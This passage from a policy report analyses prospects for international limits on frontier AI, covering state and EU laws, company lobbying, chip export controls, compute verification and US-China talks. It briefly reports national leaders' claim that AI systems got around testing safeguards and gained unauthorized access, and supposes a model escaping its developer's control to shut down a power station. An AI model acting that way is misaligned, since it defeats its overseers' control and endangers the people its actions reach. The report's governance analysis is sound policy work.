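The laws now in force probably place very little burden on large developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest American bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The state's later law, SB 53, dropped this requirement. New York lets developers include the required information about a new model in a system card, a document that many already publish.

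The available cost estimates are mostly for other kinds of AI. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. That amount could matter to a small software company, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of testing a frontier model.

As a rough illustration, suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue needs 100 extra employees to comply, at $500,000 each. They would cost $50 million a year, or 0.25% of revenue. The maximum fine would be $1 million for one violation in California, $3 million for a repeat violation in New York, and $600 million in the EU, so only the European penalty is large enough to affect the company's plans.

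A mandatory testing rule would require more change from some companies than others. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A rule helps companies that already do this testing, because their competitors have to catch up. That creates some pressure for a level playing field, but mainly among companies under the same law.

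Foreign competition would matter more if the government could delay a release. Suppose an American developer is four months ahead of a foreign rival, and having the best model on the market is worth $300 million a month. If a two-month licensing process applies only to the American company, it loses half its lead, worth $600 million. If the rival also has to wait two months, the American company keeps its full lead. The company would therefore have a strong reason to want a similar rule abroad.

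MONITOR and SAFE could create costs of this kind. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, so American developers may already face some of these costs. As with CFCs, the rules governments are still considering could therefore matter more than the ones companies already follow.

### What the companies want

The four companies in this table have all tried to influence the rules, but in different directions.

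| Company | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53; drafted a federal bill that would override some state laws | Signed the EU code |
| OpenAI | Called for licensing in 2023; asked in 2025 for federal policy to override state AI laws | Signed the EU code; proposed an international inspection agency in 2023 |
| Google | Asked in 2025 for federal policy to override state laws on frontier models | Signed the EU code, but warned that European rules could slow AI there |
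| Meta | Set up political funds in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry | Refused to sign the EU code |

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

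The draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would have required evaluators to register but not to get a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

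Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a fuller defence from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said congressional offices wanted the company's existing proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like in law. But a company usually circulates a bill it would be content to see passed, so the draft is good evidence of what Anthropic would accept.

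OpenAI's position is also mixed. In December 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of the future. But Brockman has given money to Leading the Future, a political fund that set out to discourage AI regulation. The fund started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups supporting AI safety raised more (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

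No large AI company has quite followed DuPont in backing international limits that would bind its competitors. OpenAI came close in substance in 2023, when it proposed that inspectors check the most capable projects in any country, but it has since spent more effort on domestic law. Anthropic offered its 2025 transparency framework for use "at the federal, state, or international level". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written an essay on pacing AI development, but Cimino said in October that the company was still working out whether those ideas could become policy.

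The companies have had little commercial reason to go further. Most of their recent requests concern whether the federal government or the states will regulate them, because Congress might still replace the state laws with one that is easier to comply with. American companies that worry about Chinese competitors can also ask their government to restrict chip exports, which slows those competitors without requiring a treaty.

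This could change quickly. If Congress passes a licensing law that companies don't expect to get repealed, they will have the same choice as CFC producers in 1986. Democrats' victory in the November elections and the weakness of Leading the Future make a stricter law more likely than it was a year ago.

### What would replace a frontier model?

AI has no obvious equivalent of the profitable substitutes for CFCs, though there are two partial ones.

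One is a narrower system, such as a model that predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot write computer code. The New York law covers only models designed for general use, so it would not apply to a narrow system, however much compute the developer used. Google has developed successful systems of this kind. But companies pay for frontier models largely because one model can do many jobs, and a narrow system can replace it in only some of them.

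The other is a safer way to build or run a general model, such as better monitoring or stronger limits on what it can do without permission. A company with a good method could benefit if the law required everyone to use it. But so far the main developers publish much of their safety research, so competitors can use it for free. A reputation for safety may win Anthropic customers, but a law that made every model equally safe would reduce that advantage.

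Outside evaluators have the clearest financial interest in regulation. Illinois already requires third-party evaluation, and a federal requirement would give evaluators a much larger market. But they are much smaller than the AI companies, so they are unlikely to have the influence that chemical producers had.

### Is there a template?

The American state laws are close copies of one another. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*), and New York then rewrote its own law to match, which made that law weaker. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that New York adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

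European rules have a similar structure but a different scope.

| | California | New York | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
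| Harms the rules focus on | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | Also includes single deaths, violations of rights and environmental harm |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose whether it took place | Same | Expected, with exceptions |

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about 15 trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. By that count, the strictest European duties would cover about six times as many models as the American thresholds. Both counts are probably too low because developers publish little about their training compute.

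Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and shuts down a power station, injuring a worker. The company would have two days to report it under the European code, three in New York and 15 in California. It could meet all three deadlines by reporting to everybody within two days. A treaty could set a maximum deadline and leave countries free to require faster reports.

The definitions of harm would be harder to combine, since they differ even within the United States. The state laws require the harm to come from a single incident, but the Great American AI Act, a federal draft examined in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, does not. If a model contributed to two attacks that each seriously injured 30 people, neither would be large enough to meet the state definition, but the federal wording could allow regulators to count the injuries together.

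The rules still overlap substantially. CSIS found that all nine sets call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risks. The American bills all cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most also cover loss of control. Negotiators could start with these dangers and leave manipulation and violations of rights to national law. They could copy less from China's current measures because those were written mainly to control public content.

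### Has the EU changed conduct elsewhere?

On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission presents the law as a way for Europe "to play a leading role globally". The evidence for this is mixed. CSIS says the EU may have influenced American rules, but concludes that the similarities between American and European rules probably do not come from Europe exporting its law. The American compute threshold comes from an order President Biden issued in 2023. Many of the same people and companies worked on both sets of rules. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the European code.

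South Korea seems to have borrowed from both the EU and the US. Its law sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk one, and uses the American threshold for frontier models.

The EU has probably influenced companies more than other governments have been influenced by it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed its code, and in 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept participation in the code as one way of complying with state law. Tests done for Europe, like a tanker's double hull, also serve other markets, so a developer does not need to repeat them for customers elsewhere. But it is hard to say how much extra testing the EU has caused, since the companies that signed already had safety frameworks.

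Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold some of its new models from the EU because of uncertainty about the rules. The AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market, so it has less effect on a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. California and New York require large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

American opposition is another limit. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A large European fine on an American AI developer could lead to retaliation, as the charge on foreign flights nearly did. American pressure may have contributed to the 2026 postponement, but Europe's own doubts also gave it reasons to delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters of the postponement talked about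 simplification and competitiveness, and argues that it only provided more time.

The White House has also opposed state regulation, and in December 2025 it ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But its demand for outside auditors suggests that it now objects less to safety checks themselves. That could make a common standard easier to negotiate, even if Washington still opposes European enforcement against American companies.

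### How the home-market conditions stand

| Condition | Verdict in December 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A binding, costly rule | Mostly unmet: the laws bind, but probably cost large developers little | A licensing law that delays releases and is hard to repeal |
| Affordable compliance | Met for publishing and reporting; unknown for limits on capabilities | Published data on the cost of evaluations and delays |
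| A profitable substitute | Unmet: no major developer clearly gains from replacing general models | A safety method that one company controls and others must buy |
| Market leverage | Partly met: the EU influences companies more than governments | A large European fine, or American entry conditions for foreign models |
| A usable template | Met among American states; partly met between the United States and Europe | Agreement on which harms a common rule should cover |

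## Rival AI powers: chip supply, checking compliance and shared danger

American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest AI models, so an agreement to limit frontier AI would achieve little without both countries. Whether they could reach one depends on how concentrated the chip supply is, whether compliance can be checked, whether both countries recognize a shared harm, and whether either expects to gain by staying out.

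### Who makes the chips

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialized chips working together. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. Its main manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these. American and Japanese firms make much of the other chipmaking equipment.

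Chip supply is therefore more concentrated than CFC supply was in the 1970s, when DuPont, the largest producer, had nearly a quarter of world capacity. But this applies only to chips, since anyone who gets hold of a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can copy the model.

### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to send China the most advanced AI chips, along with the equipment and expertise to make them. It justified the rule by citing China's use of such chips in weapons and surveillance. The rule also covered chips that foreign firms made with American technology, so TSMC had to comply.

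The controls would have failed if Dutch and Japanese firms had sold China the machines that American firms were barred from selling. American equipment makers also wanted similar rules for their foreign rivals. In January 2023 the three governments reached an informal, unpublished understanding. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands, which had already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, restricted exports of some older ones in September. An American rule led to a non-binding arrangement among suppliers in under four months, much faster than in any of the historical cases.

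American policy has since changed direction several times.

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China |
| January–May 2025 | Issued a licensing system covering most of the world, then dropped it before companies had to comply |
| April–August 2025 | Blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, then allowed it in return for 15% of the revenue |
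| December 2025 | Agreed to allow the stronger H200 in return for a 25% share |
| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres abroad that rent restricted chips to Chinese companies |

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where buyers might pass them on to China. American companies operating there are mostly exempt. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers.

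The H200 is still the best chip China is allowed to buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

### A lead over a rival, or a limit on a danger?

The chip controls resemble a supplier regime in that a few exporting countries refuse to sell the same goods to the same buyer. A supplier regime tries to stop a dangerous product from spreading, but the United States also uses its controls to stay ahead of a competitor. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

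The missile regime also favoured its members, who kept their own missiles, but several of its former targets were able to join. China, by contrast, cannot earn access to the best chips by limiting its models or letting inspectors into its data centres, so the controls put little pressure on it to accept a common rule.

The controls also place no limit on American developers. If training a very capable model is dangerous wherever it happens, moving the chips from a Chinese data centre to an American one does not remove the danger. The best safety argument for the controls is that a longer lead could give American companies extra time to test their models more carefully, but the controls do not require them to do so.

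China also has leverage. It controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need, and put export controls on them in 2025, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Each country can therefore hurt the other by withholding supplies, which could help them bargain but also makes each want to depend less on the other.

### What gets past the controls

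The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026)). If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. The estimate may be far from the true figure because smuggling is hidden. House Democrats have asked for records of a Singapore investigation into diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

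Until the November rule, Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips abroad. SemiAnalysis expects them to respond by training models in China and running them in foreign data centres.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, though nobody knows how large the gap would be without chip controls. A seven-month gap is short enough to cause a problem for any rule that binds only American developers, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Suppose an American model becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer blocks such requests. If a Chinese company releases the weights of an equally capable model seven months later, users can download it and remove its safeguards, and chip controls can't stop them.

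The condition of concentrated supply is met for chips but not at all for finished models. However, the countries that control the chip supply are using it to compete with China.

### What inspectors could count

An agreement could limit the amount of computation used to train a model. Large training runs are hard to hide. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. About 32,000 of these chips could finish in 90 days, but they would draw 48 megawatts, as much as roughly 40,000 American homes. Inspectors could look for that demand in electricity records and satellite images. A developer that used only 3,200 chips to avoid attention would need two and a half years.

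Chips are easiest to count when they are made, because few factories make them. Inspectors could record each new chip and later check where it was. Chips already in circulation would be harder to trace, because inspectors would first have to find them. If a million restricted chips are in China, they could carry out about 30 such training runs at once.

Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing, since companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. Researchers have suggested that developers keep a log of each training run, with saved copies of the model. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and compare the results with the log. If 5% of the log's entries were false and inspectors checked 50 of them, they would have a 92% chance of picking at least one false entry. But these checks would not reveal a data centre that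 the developer had never declared.

A more ambitious proposal would give each country a digital key to the others' AI chips, so that it could stop the chips from working by withholding the key. Finke hopes that governments will build such a system but assumes they will have to manage without one. Without it, he thinks, the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation.

### What they could not count

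Better algorithms and training data let developers do more with the same chips, so Finke points out that progress would continue under a limit on computation. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a training run at the limit of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ today. Inspectors cannot keep track of new ideas, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit or accept that models would improve.

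Copied weights also make compliance difficult to check, because they fit on a few storage drives and a country that stole them would not need a large training run.

Governments would also worry about being caught unprepared if another country left the agreement or a country outside it caught up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing. He also proposes a new organization that would decide, after a fixed period, when developers could safely use more computation.

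Checking large training runs therefore seems feasible in principle, but governments have not built a system for it. The earlier agreements that worked without inspectors offer little guidance, because they required much less of military rivals. Finke notes that states accepted nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Whether they would accept inspections for AI depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is.

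### Have the incidents of 2026 changed governments' minds?

In September 2026 a group of national leaders published President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They did not name the systems. The leaders made three requests:

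- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- United Nations members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

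On 21 September the signatories represented the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and Turkey. A day later the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the statement stayed open for others to join. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, although Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

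France then organized the Paris Call of 9 November. Its first signatories included France, five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of test results. They also promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent evaluation. The version on the French president's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the urgent aims, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

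By signing Macron's Paris Call, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly supported common standards, which could make a later treaty easier. But the declaration is voluntary, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

So far the incidents have given leaders a reason to speak out, but no government has accepted a binding international duty because of them. This is closer to the response after Three Mile Island than the response after Chernobyl, whose fallout other countries could measure for themselves. When a model breaks into a computer system, the public mostly depends on the developer or the victim to report it, and governments may disagree about whether the model, a criminal or a foreign state was responsible.

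A more serious incident could have a larger effect, especially if it harmed people in several countries. Governments could then quickly turn plans for sharing incident reports into a treaty, as they did with the nuclear guidelines after Chernobyl, but only if they had agreed on the details beforehand.

### What China has proposed

In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organization. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, sets out a possible design in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). He recommends a framework convention followed by protocols, so governments could add duties as they agreed on them. The organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI, monitor compliance, and help poorer countries get technology and computing power. Military AI would need separate treaties.

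This is Huang's plan, not the Chinese government's. His proposed fund for technology transfer and shared pool of computing power would be hard to reconcile with American export controls, but they could appeal to developing countries, much as the fund and extra time to comply in the ozone agreement did.

Chinese officials have also warned about losing control of AI. A safety framework they published in September 2025 lists preventing loss of control among its principles. In November 2026, President Xi Jinping told President Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and make sure it always remains under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

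These warnings show that China publicly recognizes the danger, but not that it would slow its own developers. American officials make similar statements. The condition of recognized harm is therefore partly met, because both governments accept that AI could be dangerous but neither has said that the danger is serious enough to justify limiting its own models.

### American-Chinese talks

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because of whom each side sent. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government already favored this for its own reasons, so neither gave up much by agreeing.

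The talks became more regular in 2026. In September the US and China discussed AI within their trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), he kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

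During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both sides agreed to set up the warning channel and hold another round of talks in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

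Bessent said the presidents agreed at Shenzhen that major military operations should always involve a human decision. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI.

Like the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, the warning channel calls for countries to report problems but does not limit what they build. It is much less specific than the convention, however. The governments have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). A country might also hesitate to report an incident that revealed how capable its newest model was.

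Further agreements of this kind seem possible because they do not restrict competition. In *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (Yicai Global, 2026), Zhang Yue thinks it unrealistic to expect either country to stop competing over chips and frontier models. He suggests that they cooperate on incident reports and recognize each other's safety tests, which would also save companies money.

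### Would either power gain by staying out?

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. An example with numbers invented for this report shows what would have to be true for their argument to hold.

Suppose each country has 100 if both hold back. If only one races, it gains 30 and the other loses 30. Racing also creates a chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 400. The table shows one country's expected result at three levels of danger.

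| Chance of disaster if one races / both race | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the other races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 7.5% | 100 | 110 | 50 | 70 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 10% / 15% | 100 | 90 | 30 | 40 | Do the same as the other |
| 20% / 30% | 100 | 50 | −10 | −20 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

At every level of danger, both countries do better if both hold back than if both race. But when the danger is low, each has a reason to race. When it is high, each should hold back even without an agreement. An agreement is most useful when the danger is in between, because neither country then wants to race if it expects the other to hold back.

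An essay in Fortune (2026) compares the American-Chinese rivalry to this middle case, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone.

The hardest part of mutual restraint is confidence in the other side. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes restraint depend on each side being confident enough that the other is also constrained. With the paper's middle numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Distrust is a stronger objection to restraint than doubts about the size of the danger, because it still applies when both governments take the danger seriously. Better ways to check compliance would help, but improvements in algorithms could remain hidden.

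The example also treats the two countries as equals, although China is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A deal that stopped both countries where they are now would make the American lead permanent. If the deal instead let both develop models up to the level American companies have already reached, China could catch up within months.

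An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers could then get transformative AI at about the same time and neither could dominate the other. China Books Review's *Before parity* says credible talks on control will probably not be possible until China has comparable capabilities, as the Soviet Union did in nuclear arms control. It suggests that, until then, a country whose model goes well beyond the current state of the art should give others time to strengthen their defences.

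For now, both governments act as if either the danger or their trust in each other is low enough to make racing worthwhile, so the last condition is unmet. Other countries cannot solve this with their own agreement, as European governments did on personal data, because refusing to import a foreign model would not protect them from a cyberattack that used it.

Salib thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to encourage a deal that limits both countries. Chip controls would be an obvious way to do this, and the threat would be more persuasive if China could get the chips by accepting a deal. But the United States would have to put its own models under the same limits and be willing to discuss the export controls that Bessent kept out of the September talks.

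## Should national AI rules come first? The competing views

Frontier AI meets few of the conditions that favoured earlier agreements, and people who study the problem disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Some want governments to pass national laws and link them later. Others want them to set up an international body alongside national laws, negotiate a treaty now, or prepare for a time when governments want one. Still others oppose binding AI safety treaties.

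### Build outward from national rules

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with the companies in one country. Its government would gradually tighten four kinds of duty:

1. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before training starts.
2. Rules on protecting models from theft would become stricter and more detailed.
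3. Large data centres would send auditors anonymized reports of how they use their chips, and might later have to accept inspections.
4. Independent experts would test finished models, and regulators could stop a company from releasing one.

An international agency would then harmonize and monitor the national systems. Finally, under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

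Belfield argues that each step creates pressure for the next, because governments with their own rules want to close loopholes and stop free riders. Chips would give them leverage, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

The missile regime is a closer precedent for the chip agreement than nuclear energy, which he uses as his model. Four countries that the regime had once targeted joined it after the United States offered access to launch technology. Suppliers can therefore offer access in exchange for restraint. A similar offer of chips might not tempt China, though, which has bought few of the advanced chips it is already allowed to import.

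National rules are also easy to undo. Belfield built partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked four months after Belfield wrote. Support for stricter rules has since returned. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for governments to be able to block or reverse the release of models that outside testers judge too dangerous. Such a law could create pressure for a level playing field, which the present reporting laws do not.

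### Design national and international rules together

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues argue that regulating country by country would leave some places with weak rules and others with incompatible ones. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, against minimum standards. National regulators would still oversee their own companies, so a country with leading developers would not have to show its developers' secrets to foreign inspectors. The plan does not cover military AI.

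Certified countries would ban imports of AI-dependent goods from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. A country might have to impose these bans to keep its own certificate. Suppose 50 countries are certified and one of them wants to keep trading with an uncertified neighbour. Ordinary sanctions would let it do so quietly and leave enforcement to the other 49. Under this plan, it could lose access to all their markets, so it would have to persuade them to stop enforcing the rule too.

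Trager and colleagues take their models from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The history of aviation safety, in which international standards and national enforcement each needed the other, supports them fairly well. The International Civil Aviation Organization had set standards for decades before the United States began checking in 1992 whether foreign regulators met them and restricting airlines from countries that fell short. The organization started its own audits a few years later.

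The history of shipping rules gives less support. The United States passed its double-hull law before the International Maritime Organization acted, but American threats later helped to delay a worldwide rule on emissions. A ban on uncertified AI would have little effect if the United States did not take part, because few countries could do without American software. Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the ban, since they cannot tell which model was used to design a car or write its code.

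Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held one in November 2023, but it produced only a non-binding declaration, and three years later no certifying body exists. According to Tech Policy Press's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, China and 28 other countries have created the World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States relies on executive power and company proposals. If each camp writes its own standards, that could cause the fragmentation the certification plan was meant to prevent.

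### Negotiate a treaty now

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that company leaders' own warnings about AI call for urgent international legal efforts. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) give three reasons why national law is not enough. The chip supply chain crosses borders, so checking compliance requires cooperation. The harms also cross borders, and countries that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

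One review of treaty proposals recommends a treaty with a compute threshold. Developers above it would face audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The proposals reviewed set thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. The lowest is 100,000 times below California's, so these treaties could cover many models that the American state laws don't.

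The power to pause depends on tests that may not be good enough. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's 2024 warning that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Negotiators would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Weak tests will let dangerous models through if auditors must prove danger, but could stop almost everything if developers must prove safety.

Supporters of early negotiation cite several precedents. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* adds the ozone layer, climate change, and recent United Nations agreements on cybercrime and ocean conservation. The recent agreements show that countries can still conclude treaties despite their divisions, but neither limits a technology that the leading powers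 are racing to build. The ozone precedent is a poor argument for skipping national rules, because the threat of an American rule helped win industry's support.

The Kyoto Protocol is a better test of negotiating before passing national laws. It led the European Union to create its emissions trading system, but the United States never ratified it. An early treaty can therefore push willing governments to legislate but fail to bind unwilling ones. An AI treaty that either the United States or China refused to join would leave out many of the strongest developers.

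### Prepare, and wait for the politics to change

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that better treaty designs will not help much while no major AI power wants a treaty that the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help. Inspections would expose secrets that the United States and China guard closely. Middle powers have little leverage.

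Leicht adds that governments' priorities will change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU AI Act began as a technical law on a minor subject. It almost failed once AI became politically important, because senior politicians had little reason to keep the compromises their officials had made. Treaty talks that began with deepfakes or jobs could fail in the same way once security became the main concern.

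His examples are narrow agreements that became possible when incentives changed. In 1922 the Washington Naval Treaty halted a race to build warships after Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal addressed one danger from one country. China and Russia supported it, and Iran mostly complied, but it did not last.

The naval treaty shows that agreement can come without a disaster, but its negotiators had an easier job because the five signatories had fought on the same side in the First World War and battleships are hard to hide. Some of Leicht's evidence is now out of date. He wrote that the United States had no regulatory standard to export and that middle powers paid little attention to AI. Congress now has several detailed bills, and more than 20 national leaders have called for mandatory testing. Trump's rejection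 of global AI rules in November 2026 still supports Leicht's main point.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, expect the opening to come from a crisis. They give most attention to three cases:

- In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital standards, known as Basel III.
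- In 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Governments strengthened their cybersecurity agencies afterwards.
- In the COVID-19 pandemic, governments improvised, and their responses were disjointed.

They conclude that a crisis works best when it harms the major powers alike and when capable institutions already exist. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and build the means to shut models down. Chatham House suggests that drafting could begin now if governments left the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until a treaty was ready for approval. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) also favour strengthening existing international bodies, which they see as the most realistic path whether or not a crisis comes.

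The response to Chernobyl supports the advice to prepare, since the two treaties of 1986 built on existing IAEA guidelines. But those treaties covered only warnings and assistance, and Fukushima produced no new treaty. Basel III takes effect through national rules rather than a treaty. These cases suggest that a crisis can quickly produce duties to share information, but not necessarily limits on what companies may build.

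In finance and nuclear power, national regulators supplied much of the expertise that governments needed after a crisis. Anyone who expects an AI crisis therefore has a good reason to support national regulation now, even if it creates no pressure for a treaty.

### Avoid binding treaties

In the Lawfare essay *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) accept that governments should talk about AI safety but think the United States would be foolish to agree to binding limits. They argue that countries disagree on what "safe" and "fair" mean, and that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse. In their view, states also cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, so rivals could use the agreement to catch up with or overtake the United States.

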